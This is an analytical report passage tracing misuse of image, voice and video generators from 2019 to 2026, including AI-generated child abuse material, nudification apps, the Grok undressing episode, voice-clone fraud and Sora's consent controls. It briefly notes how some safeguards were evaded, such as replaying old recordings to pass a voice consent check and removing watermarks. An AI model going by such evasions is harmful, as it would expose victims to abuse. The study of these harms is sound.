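OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data because the model would otherwise learn to make explicit pictures on request, and might return them to people who had asked for something innocent. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page also describes filters that checked typed requests and uploaded images, and monitoring by software and human reviewers. OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

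OpenAI released the system in stages, as it had with GPT-2, but it increased the number of users instead of the size of the model. It planned to add up to 1,000 people a week from May and invited a million in July. By September anyone could join, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported 1.5 million users making more than two million images a day.

Early results looked good. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over three million images by 18 May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations.

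These figures are weak evidence about what the public would do, because OpenAI had picked users it trusted, and they knew it was watching. The count also leaves out anything OpenAI's systems failed to recognise. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can keep explicit misuse low for a while.

### Stable Diffusion and the loss of control

Stable Diffusion came out the same year with open weights. Farid told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that it had "zero guardrails" and that it took about an hour to get a copy running. Users could request violent or sexual pictures of anyone by name.

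Responsibility for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was spread unusually widely. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) traces the history of the model, which Runway released in October 2022. Runway had built on work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI had supplied the computing power. The training images came from a collection that the non-profit LAION had assembled with money from Stability AI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Once the model's files were public, none of these organisations could refuse a user's request.

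Hobbyists then *fine-tuned* the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of images, and many used pornography for this. In 2024 Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, found that these altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to produce AI abuse images in the dark web communities it studied. (The dark web is the part of the internet that can be reached only with software that hides users' identities.) The model was two years old by then and better ones existed, so offenders evidently did not need the latest technology.

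Thorn also regarded developers' precautions as crucial, but thought they would probably have had limited effect here unless the hobbyists had taken the same care. That seems right to me for training data, because a user who can fine-tune a model can put back what the developer took out. Cleaning the data would still have made the worst uses harder for people without the skill or material to fine-tune a model.

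In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the LAION collection contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and published a corrected version in August 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face at about the same time, probably because Runway took it down. Thorn found no sign that other sites had removed their copies. By then the model had been public for nearly two years.

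### The first AI-generated child abuse images

*Generative ML and CSAM*, a June 2023 report by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online services, was among the first to document child sexual abuse material (CSAM) generated or altered by AI. It found that people were already making CSAM with open-source models, and predicted that sexual images indistinguishable from photographs would be common "in the very near future".

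The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, saw its first AI-generated examples in spring 2023, about half a year after Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5. These early images had obvious mistakes. By October, the foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reported that even trained analysts could not tell the most convincing images from photographs.

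The charity had examined all 20,254 AI images posted to one dark web forum in September. Its analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and assessed the other 11,108. They judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law, and 2,562 of these (86%) were realistic enough to count as photographs. On this forum at least, the June prediction had come true within about four months.

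The 20,254 figure is therefore not a count of abuse images. Even the 2,978 may not be typical, because the analysts looked at a single forum where a few prolific users had posted many of the images. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports much less on the open web, with 51 web addresses containing criminal AI images in all of 2023.

The charity's reports of criminal AI material rose from this low base by 380% in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, with video making up a growing part. These were still a small share of all the CSAM it dealt with. Thorn had likewise found that realistic AI images stayed at around 1% of the files in its sample of offender communities between 2023 and 2024.

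A share of 1% understates the harm in one respect, because some offenders fine-tune models on pictures of real victims, so that a child whom police rescued years ago appears in new images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 specialised models on one forum, including some that reproduced identified victims. Realistic fakes can also lead investigators to search for a child who does not exist, which delays the search for a real one.

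A developer could have found a precedent for this harm in face-swaps by asking people whose job was to look at such material. The Internet Watch Foundation had already been seeing deepfakes of famous children for a long time, although nothing in Deeptrace's 2019 count of deepfake videos pointed to children.

### Nudification apps in schools

The first app for "undressing" women in photographs appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Better image generators then made such tools easier to build and use. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open-source image models of 2021–2022 as a marked step up from face-swapping, because people without technical expertise could misuse them too.

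As a result, the victims came to include schoolchildren. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make nude images of girls in their school from ordinary photographs and shared them in messaging groups. A similar case caused an uproar at a high school in New Jersey that autumn. By March 2024, police in Florida had arrested middle-school pupils accused of doing the same to their classmates.

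Surveys suggest that these were not isolated cases. *Harm without limits* cites research from the UK Safer Internet Centre in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their own age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. At Report Remove, a British service where children can report sexual images of themselves, 21% of reports involved digitally altered material, though this includes alterations made without AI. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls were posting less online to protect themselves, an effect that incident databases would not record.

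Safeguards for a product's users don't protect victims who don't use it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes this point about Almendralejo, where the girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no setting on their own accounts could have helped them. The study suggests checking that the person depicted has consented and restricting what the generator will produce.

The makers of nudification apps have little reason to add such checks, since undressing people is what they sell. Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* says these services make millions and reach millions of people. Lawmakers have been slow to ban the apps. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, but did not ban the apps. Britain committed to a ban in December 2025, and a European Union ban began to apply only in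 December 2026.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Until the end of 2025, a person who wanted to digitally undress someone in a photograph usually had to find a specialised service. Then Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns the social media platform X, gave X's users a similar ability. The new feature, which Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates to 29 December, let people alter photographs with xAI's chatbot, Grok. A user could ask Grok's public account on X to change a stranger's picture, and the altered version would appear in public.

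xAI had loosened its restrictions on sexual content before. It had added a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, as TechSpot noted. Indicator also cites a CNN report that the wave of abuse followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with limits on Grok's image and video generation.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's X account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others were apparently ordinary X users. One person got Grok to add a swastika bikini to a photograph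 of a Holocaust survivor, which suggests that the aim was sometimes to humiliate more than to arouse.

The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated how many of the images were sexual, and the Center's estimate was higher.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
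| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | About 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. Each sampled image represented about 231 images on X, which gives a total of 3.0 million sexualised images.

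With a random sample of this size, chance alone should shift the estimated total by only about 1% either way. The Center's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Even if the Center classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The larger problem is that the number of images made without consent is unknown. The Center did not examine the original photographs or users' prompts, or determine whether the people shown had agreed, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its estimate of three million sexualised images could therefore include women who were already wearing swimsuits in the originals, as well as performers who asked Grok to undress their own pictures for publicity, which Indicator saw happening.

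The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The two estimates are closer than they look because the *Times* counted only women, and the Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Neither total includes pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

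Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Even by the lower estimate, Grok's account posted more than 43,000 sexualised images a day on average. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

### The restrictions and what came after

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. X imposed the first real limit on 8 or 9 January, when it restricted image generation by the account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress people in images.

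On 14 January, X announced that no user, paying or not, could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

Governments reacted quickly, but mostly with investigations. Britain, India, Malaysia and several other countries opened inquiries, and the European Commission told X to keep its documents until the end of 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act already covered intimate deepfakes, but its requirement that platforms remove them within 48 hours of a complaint would not take effect until May. Indicator doubted whether the law would cover bikini pictures.

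Later in 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that in January its analysts had seen an offender share 16 images on a dark web forum and claim to have made them with Grok. Three were criminal under British law, though the analysts could not confirm where they came from. Most users of such forums seemed unwilling to try Grok, because using a large company's service to make CSAM risked identification and arrest.

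This suggests that open models and hosted services attract somewhat different abusers. A committed offender will take the trouble to set up a model that nobody can monitor. Someone who digitally undresses a stranger on X as a joke, or to punish her for an opinion, probably wouldn't do it if they first had to spend an hour installing a model. A hosted service with weak filters can therefore add many abusers while being little use to the most dangerous ones.

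### A failure of prediction or of action

By December 2025, it was easy to predict that people would use Grok's new feature to undress women in images. Hobbyists had been making sexual deepfakes for eight years, and pupils had been making them of their classmates for at least two. Congress had passed a law about such images that year, and the British government promised to ban the tools for making them in the same month that X launched the feature. xAI could have known all this, so its failure on this type of harm was a failure to act.

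Musk publicly held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But thousands of sexualised images were appearing every hour, so most of the people making them were unlikely to face any consequences. The rule might be reasonable if abusers were few and easy to punish.

X imposed a broad restriction on its chatbot's account 16 days after the launch, and nothing in the sequence of events suggests that it could not have done so on the first day. A better defence is that no company had solved the problem. Indicator notes that *Wired* had found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make sexualised images without consent too. But an imperfect filter still reduces how many people succeed, and those companies' chatbots did not post the results under the victims' own photographs.

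The scale of the abuse was harder to foresee. Someone extrapolating from Mr. Deepfakes or the nudification apps would have expected far fewer images, because those services had no comparable audience. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Grok's image feature was also free at first, and the platform's owner was promoting it with a joke about the same use that people went on to abuse. An outside forecaster could not have learned most of this from studying the model, but xAI knew its own plans for price and design, so it was better placed than anyone else to predict the scale.

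It is difficult to say how much each factor contributed. Output rose after Musk's post, which came two days after the feature appeared, so publicity evidently mattered. Output fell when X began charging for access, but public anger was growing by then and Indicator expected the craze to fade anyway. Price probably accounts for some of the fall, though we can't measure its share without a comparable platform that kept the feature free.

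Abuse also appeared sooner where image generators were easier to access. The Internet Watch Foundation first saw AI-generated CSAM about half a year after Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, though offenders may have started earlier in places it could not see. On X, where people could use Grok without installing anything or looking for other users, mass abuse took only days. A forecaster who assumed the same delay for Grok as for Stable Diffusion would have greatly overestimated the time available to prepare.

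The other precedent, disinformation from text generators, also correctly predicted the type of harm. In January 2026, fake pictures of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro's capture spread widely on social media, and the maker of one popular image said he had used a Google model. A few days earlier, fake images and careless articles had helped draw thousands of New Yorkers to a fireworks show that did not exist. But the evidence on political images since 2022 is less extensive than the evidence of sexual abuse.

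The right precedent for Grok's safeguards was DALL-E 2, not Stable Diffusion, because xAI, like OpenAI, ran its model on its own servers. The problem has become more pressing since then because photo editing is now an ordinary feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes more consistent edits and added safeguards for the risks of more capable models. A company that offers photo editing can't refuse every photograph of a person, so its filters have to distinguish changing the background from changing the person's clothes.

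## Voice cloning, 2019–2026

Voice cloning software produces speech that sounds like a particular person saying whatever the user types. Its two most obvious precedents suggested different harms: sexual abuse, as with face-swaps, and impersonation for money, as with telephone fraud.

In their early forecasts, Brundage and colleagues and the UCL workshop participants came closer to describing telephone fraud, since both groups warned of criminals impersonating people. Neither group said how soon this would happen or how much money people would lose.

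### From long recordings to seconds of speech

Older systems usually learned one voice at a time, so a convincing copy required long recordings of the person. Newer ones first learn how voices vary across many speakers, then need only a short sample to copy a new one. OpenAI's Voice Engine, for example, needs 15 seconds of speech and no further training on the speaker. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learns to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text. To clone a voice, it starts with random noise and gradually removes the noise until the result resembles the speaker reading the text.

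By January 2026, three seconds of recorded speech could be enough to clone a voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained on over five million hours of speech in ten languages, then released for anyone to download and adapt. Almost all the data needed to clone a voice now comes from other people, and a voicemail greeting can supply the sample of the target's voice. Nudification tools changed similarly when they came to need only one photograph of the target.

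Speed also matters, because a person who gets a strange call will ask questions and expect quick answers. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model, released with its weights, that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. With a model like this, a criminal could hold a conversation in someone else's voice without using a company's service, as long as the criminal or a chatbot supplied the words quickly enough.

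A telephone call also gives the listener less to check than a video does. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes job applicants who disguise their voices in video interviews. Sometimes their lips don't match the words, or a cough doesn't line up with the picture. A listener on the telephone can't see these mismatches, and the caller can blame an odd-sounding voice on a bad line or on crying after a car accident.

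### The first frauds and the ElevenLabs launch

The best-known early case dates from 2019, when the head of a British energy company paid fraudsters about €200,000 after hearing what he took to be his boss's voice. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study from Sony AI and the Technical University of Munich, lists it among 35 incidents involving speech generators between 2019 and 2023. The study records the voice as fake audio but cites only a *Wall Street Journal* article and includes no analysis of a recording. This evidence doesn't establish that software made the voice, since a good mimic might also have fooled him. The same doubt applies to a later case on the list, in which the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company paid out $35 million.

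The evidence is much better for the misuse of ElevenLabs' voice cloner in January 2023, because the company confirmed it. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that within days of the start-up releasing a trial version, 4chan users were posting clips of celebrities' voices speaking racist, sexist and homophobic slurs. Vice found clips that imitated the podcaster Joe Rogan and the actress Emma Watson, and according to a headline collected by the AI Incident Database, Watson's cloned voice was used to read *Mein Kampf*. Trolls also cloned voice actors' voices and used them to read out the actors' home addresses.

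On 30 January 2023, ElevenLabs admitted to "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". By 1 February, it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a tool for detecting AI audio, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). xAI took 16 days to impose a comparable restriction on Grok.

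The misuse of GPT-3 was a better precedent for this than sexual abuse or telephone fraud, neither of which would have led a forecaster to expect it. Ten months before the ElevenLabs launch, OpenAI reported that people had used GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies. When a new generator is free and easy to use, the first people to abuse it may be bored and want to shock an audience. Criminals who want money have to build a scheme around it, which takes longer and attracts less notice.

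### Politicians' voices

In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that someone had made the audio with ElevenLabs' technology. Fortune (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs suspended the user's account after the audio was traced to its creator. The previous year's safeguards against trolls did not prevent the calls. Within weeks, the US communications regulator ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI voices.

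Voice cloning weakened Tim Hwang's argument that deepfakes were too much trouble for propagandists. In May 2023 the security company Recorded Future found that many cloning services were free with a registered account, and that the others rarely cost more than $5 a month. Hutiri and colleagues list fake recordings of five political figures. In one, released two days before an election in Slovakia, a party leader and a journalist appeared to discuss how to rig it. In another, the Mayor of London appeared to call for Armistice Day to be moved to make way for a pro-Palestinian march.

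Hwang may still have been right about the effect on election results. Nobody has shown that the Biden calls changed the outcome in New Hampshire, which is consistent with Simon and Altay's review of the 2024 elections. But the forecast that political deepfakes would be too expensive to make was wrong, at least for audio.

People can also impersonate an official to reach one particular person. In May 2025 the FBI issued an alert about a malicious messaging campaign whose senders posed as senior US officials. The FBI's annual report links to the alert in a passage on government impersonation, but doesn't include a count of the messages that used a cloned voice.

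### Relatives in distress and false alarms to the police

In a "grandparent" or distress scam, a caller claims to be a family member who has had an accident or other trouble and needs money at once. Hutiri and colleagues count eight cases in Newfoundland in which older people paid callers who used generated voices to pose as their grandchildren. In another case, an elderly couple in Regina almost paid. The FBI reports that criminals now also imitate other relatives and close friends, and invent other kinds of emergency.

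Phone scams in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble are older than voice cloning, and they worked when the caller was a stranger sobbing into the telephone. A grandmother who was fooled will say that she heard her grandson's voice. It may have been a clone, or she may have heard what she was afraid of hearing. Without a recording, neither she nor the police can easily tell which.

Swatting means calling the police with a false report, such as a bomb threat, to send armed officers to somebody's home or to close a school. Hutiri and colleagues describe a nationwide wave of such calls in the United States that journalists traced to a Telegram account that sold swatting as a service and used synthetic voices for its calls. The voices hid the caller's identity and let one person make many calls, and they did not have to resemble anyone to do this.

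Swatting and other hoax calls to the police were an available precedent, but people who think of the technology as voice *cloning* can easily overlook them. The idea of copying a real person brings to mind impersonation and sexual abuse, and swatting involves neither.

### What the official figures count

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses involved AI in some way. The bureau breaks the AI cases down by type of crime, but not by whether the criminal used text, images or a voice. The types most likely to involve a cloned voice look like this:

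| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Reported losses | Losses mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and distress scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | $363 million | $13 million |

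Investment fraud accounted for about 71% of the AI losses. Some of the criminals faked endorsements in the voices of celebrities or chief executives, while others used chatbots to write to thousands of people at once. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The energy company fell for a telephone version of this crime. Only about one in 180 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI.

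Victims of distress scams reported losing a little over $5 million, roughly one dollar in every 4,000 reported to the FBI, and the bureau doesn't say that every caller used a cloned voice. People aged 60 and over accounted for 39% of AI-related losses, barely more than their 37% share of all losses. The difference might be bigger if voice cloning had made older people much easier to defraud, but investment fraud is such a large part of the AI-related total that it could hide such an effect.

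All of these figures depend on what the victims noticed. Victims don't recognise a good clone, so the most successful frauds are the least likely to be labelled AI. The FBI similarly thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Some complainants may also wrongly suspect AI because the caller was unusually convincing. I would guess that the figures miss more AI frauds than they wrongly include, but they can't show how many more. They can't show a trend either, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

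Figures from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are less useful. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses up nearly 20% to $3.5 billion, but these figures do not separate AI from ordinary impersonation. Reports of people posing as the government rose by 40%, and the FTC attributes part of that rise to fake messages about unpaid road tolls, which do not require voice cloning.

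### Which precedent worked

Harms from visual deepfakes were a poor guide to harms from voice cloning. Almost all of the deepfake videos that Deeptrace counted in 2019 were pornographic. Hutiri and colleagues' detailed taxonomy of the harms in their 35 incidents ranges from financial loss to bodily injury but has no category for sexual abuse. They mention pornographic imagery only as something a similar taxonomy of image generators would need to cover.

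Cloned voices have been used for sexual abuse. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) records that the voice actor Allegra Clark discovered someone had put a clone of her voice into a sexually explicit scene. Fake videos may include many more such cases, which a database would probably list as video. But on the available record, sexual abuse has been a minor use of voice cloning, probably because a voice, like text, doesn't show a person's body.

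A forecast based on telephone fraud would have correctly identified the main way to make money from a cloned voice, which is to impersonate somebody the listener trusts. But it would have been little better than the baseline assumption that criminals will use new tools for existing crimes. It would have missed the ElevenLabs trolls and the fake recordings of politicians. Even for fraud, it would have given little idea of the scale, which remains uncertain after several years of cases.

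A forecaster could have done better by asking who accepts a voice as evidence and acts on it quickly. Families do, as do employees who take instructions from a manager by telephone, and police, who have to respond to an emergency call before they can check it. Some banks and government offices also used customers' voices as passwords. Journalists in Australia, Europe and the United States got past such systems with clones of their own voices. Nobody lost money in these tests, but they exposed a weakness that neither face-swaps nor ordinary telephone fraud would have revealed.

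The taxonomy is useful here because it separates the people a speech generator can affect. Someone may be the subject of the fake, may interact with it, or may suffer from it without doing either. Image abuse usually harms the person depicted. In a distress scam, the fake imitates a grandson's voice, and his grandmother hears it and loses the money. In a swatting attack, the voice may not imitate any real person. The police hear it, and they break down the door of someone who was neither imitated nor on the call.

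Some harms on the list were caused by companies rather than by anonymous criminals. Hutiri and colleagues describe voice actors who lost income after companies trained speech generators on their recordings. Several had signed contracts allowing unlimited use of their voices, one as early as 2005, without knowing that this would come to include training speech generators. The researchers found no speech generator that was built to do harm. Banning a product therefore makes more sense for nudification apps, which have no other purpose, than for voice cloners, which are also used to narrate audiobooks.

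### OpenAI holds back Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs released its trial version. In 2023, OpenAI used the model to produce a few preset voices for ChatGPT and for outside developers, and hired voice actors to record the samples. That summer it began showing the technology to senior policymakers. OpenAI let only a small group of partners clone voices of their choice, and they started testing this late in the year.

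On 29 March 2024, two months after the Biden calls, OpenAI announced that it would preview its voice-cloning model but not release it widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the potential for misuse as the reason, and says the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". Partners testing the model had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI marked the audio so that its origin could be traced, and monitored how partners used the model.

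OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices as passwords and called for public education about deceptive AI content. Before anyone, including OpenAI itself, widely released voice-cloning technology, it wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not copy.

More than a year later, BGR noted that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine, either in ChatGPT or as a separate program. The company then gradually loosened its restrictions. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, though only for "eligible customers". OpenAI's later instructions require a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence that consents to the use of their voice, and a second recording as the sample to copy. The system rejects the recordings if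 the voices don't match.

### What withholding one model achieves

OpenAI's decision probably changed very little for a determined fraudster. The relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the harm a new system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some to the general public (Fortune, 2024). xAI has since let customers create up to 30 custom voices for free, and anyone can download the Qwen team's model.

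Many of the competing services also had weak safeguards. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs and three others only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission, while Resemble AI required a live recording, which testers got around by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript did best by making the speaker record a specific statement of consent, much as OpenAI does now.

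A criminal could fake that statement by cloning the victim's voice with another company's product, but a criminal who can already make a convincing clone has little need for a second one. The check mainly stops people who don't know of another product or won't make the effort to find one.

The best argument for OpenAI's caution is that there may be many people who would never search for a voice-cloning service but would misuse one if they already had it. If OpenAI had added cloning to ChatGPT in 2024, some of them might have imitated a teacher or a former girlfriend. The abuse of Grok later showed how many people will misuse a tool that is free and already in front of them. A company with a very large audience can add to the harm even if its technology is no better than a start-up's.

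The delay also kept Voice Engine from patients it could have helped. Doctors at a hospital group in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video she had made for a school project. Most people with similar conditions were not patients of one of OpenAI's partners. Limited release with proof of consent would seem to keep most of this benefit, though a patient who can no longer speak may be unable to read the required sentence aloud.

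Consent checks also don't prevent swatting, because the caller needs only a voice other than their own. OpenAI now lets all customers of its developer service create a new voice from a written description, with no consent recording because the voice doesn't belong to a real person. It forbids requests for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person. But an invented adult voice would work just as well for a false bomb threat, so OpenAI would have to detect the misuse from what the voice was saying.

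## Video generators, 2022–2026

Text-to-video models generate video from a typed description. They began to work in 2022, later than text, image and voice generators, so their developers had more precedents for predicting harms than the developers of those earlier systems. Face-swap videos suggested that people would use the models for sexual abuse and to fake footage of politicians. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had shown that harms depend heavily on who controls a model. By the time video generators could also produce speech, voice fraud was another precedent.

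### The models Google and Meta held back

Meta announced Make-A-Video in September 2022, and Google announced Imagen Video about a week later. Neither company let the public use its model. Google's researchers wrote that people could misuse a video generator to make fake, hateful, explicit or harmful content. In their internal tests, filters caught much of the explicit and violent material, but social biases were harder to detect. Google decided not to release the model or its code until it had reduced these problems. Meta had removed sexual images from its training data and watermarked the clips it showed, and it promised more testing before any release.

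Few of these reasons were specific to video, and Google had given much the same ones that May for withholding its image generator, Imagen. The precedent was sensible, but the video clips lasted only a few seconds and had no sound, so withholding the models probably prevented little harm in the short run. It also didn't keep the technology private for long, because researchers at Alibaba released a text-to-video model with open weights in March 2023. That model is best known for a grotesque clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. For about another year, the poor quality of generated video probably protected people more than any company's decision to withhold a model.

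### Sora's ten months of testing

OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024. The clips were far more realistic than earlier AI-generated video, but OpenAI let only safety testers and selected artists and film-makers use the model. OpenAI opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026).

At launch, OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes and CSAM, and let only some users upload pictures of people. The upload limit addressed the method behind nudification apps, which alter uploaded photographs of real people. It was a better use of precedent than a general ban on explicit requests, because it would also stop a user from animating a stranger's photograph in a humiliating way that a nudity filter would miss.

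The one public mishap of the testing period came in November 2024, when artists with early access to Sora put up a web page that let anyone use it, in protest at how OpenAI was treating them. OpenAI cut off access within hours. Stability AI couldn't do the same when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, because people had copies of the model itself rather than access through the company's servers.

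The benefit of the ten-month delay is harder to judge. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* (2026) notes that many competing video generators were available by the time of the release. Anyone determined to make a fake video could have used one of them, much as a fraudster could get a cloned voice without Voice Engine. The delay may still have kept a version of Sora with weaker safeguards from reaching ChatGPT's large audience, and the Grok episode a year later suggests that this had some value.

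### Sora 2's consent controls and labels

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the next version of Sora on 30 September, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects and a new app for making and sharing clips. A single product now combined the risks of face-swaps and voice clones with a social network that could spread the results. OpenAI added several safeguards, each against a harm that an older kind of generator had already caused.

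The main safeguard was a consent check on faces and voices. Users recorded a short video to prove their identity, and could then choose who was allowed to put them in clips. OpenAI first called this feature "cameos" but renamed it "characters" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge, iAfrica reports. The check gave people a say in how their likeness was used, which the targets of sexual deepfakes and voice cloning don't have.

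The opt-in system worked less well for people who had never signed up. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in clips soon after the launch without his agreement, and in October OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections. People who had signed up had agreed to appear, but not to any particular scene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his own likeness available and became the subject of many jokes. Such jokes were unlikely to harm Altman, but they might harm a teenager who had let her whole school use her likeness, even if she could delete the clips afterwards.

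OpenAI also blocked videos of public figures who had not opted in, which addressed fake videos of celebrities and politicians. But it exempted historical figures, who could not opt in. Users quickly made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures request the same. It still cited strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures.

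That argument has some merit, since a ban on depicting the dead would rule out much satire and history teaching. But a request system works only for families who know the videos exist and have someone to write to OpenAI for them. The earlier precedents were of limited help here because they focused on the person depicted, and in these cases the people who suffered were relatives who appeared in none of the videos.

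To address deception, OpenAI put a visible moving watermark on downloaded clips. Within days, websites were offering to remove it. Each file also contained provenance data, a signed record that AI had made the video, in a format that several technology companies had agreed on. The record is useful only if the next platform keeps it and shows it to viewers. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms that October, only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real.

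Better labelling would have helped with hoaxes but done little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, for whom the consent check and the limits on uploads mattered far more.

### Why Sora closed

Sora is no longer available. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that the app had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, which might suggest that OpenAI closed it because of misuse.

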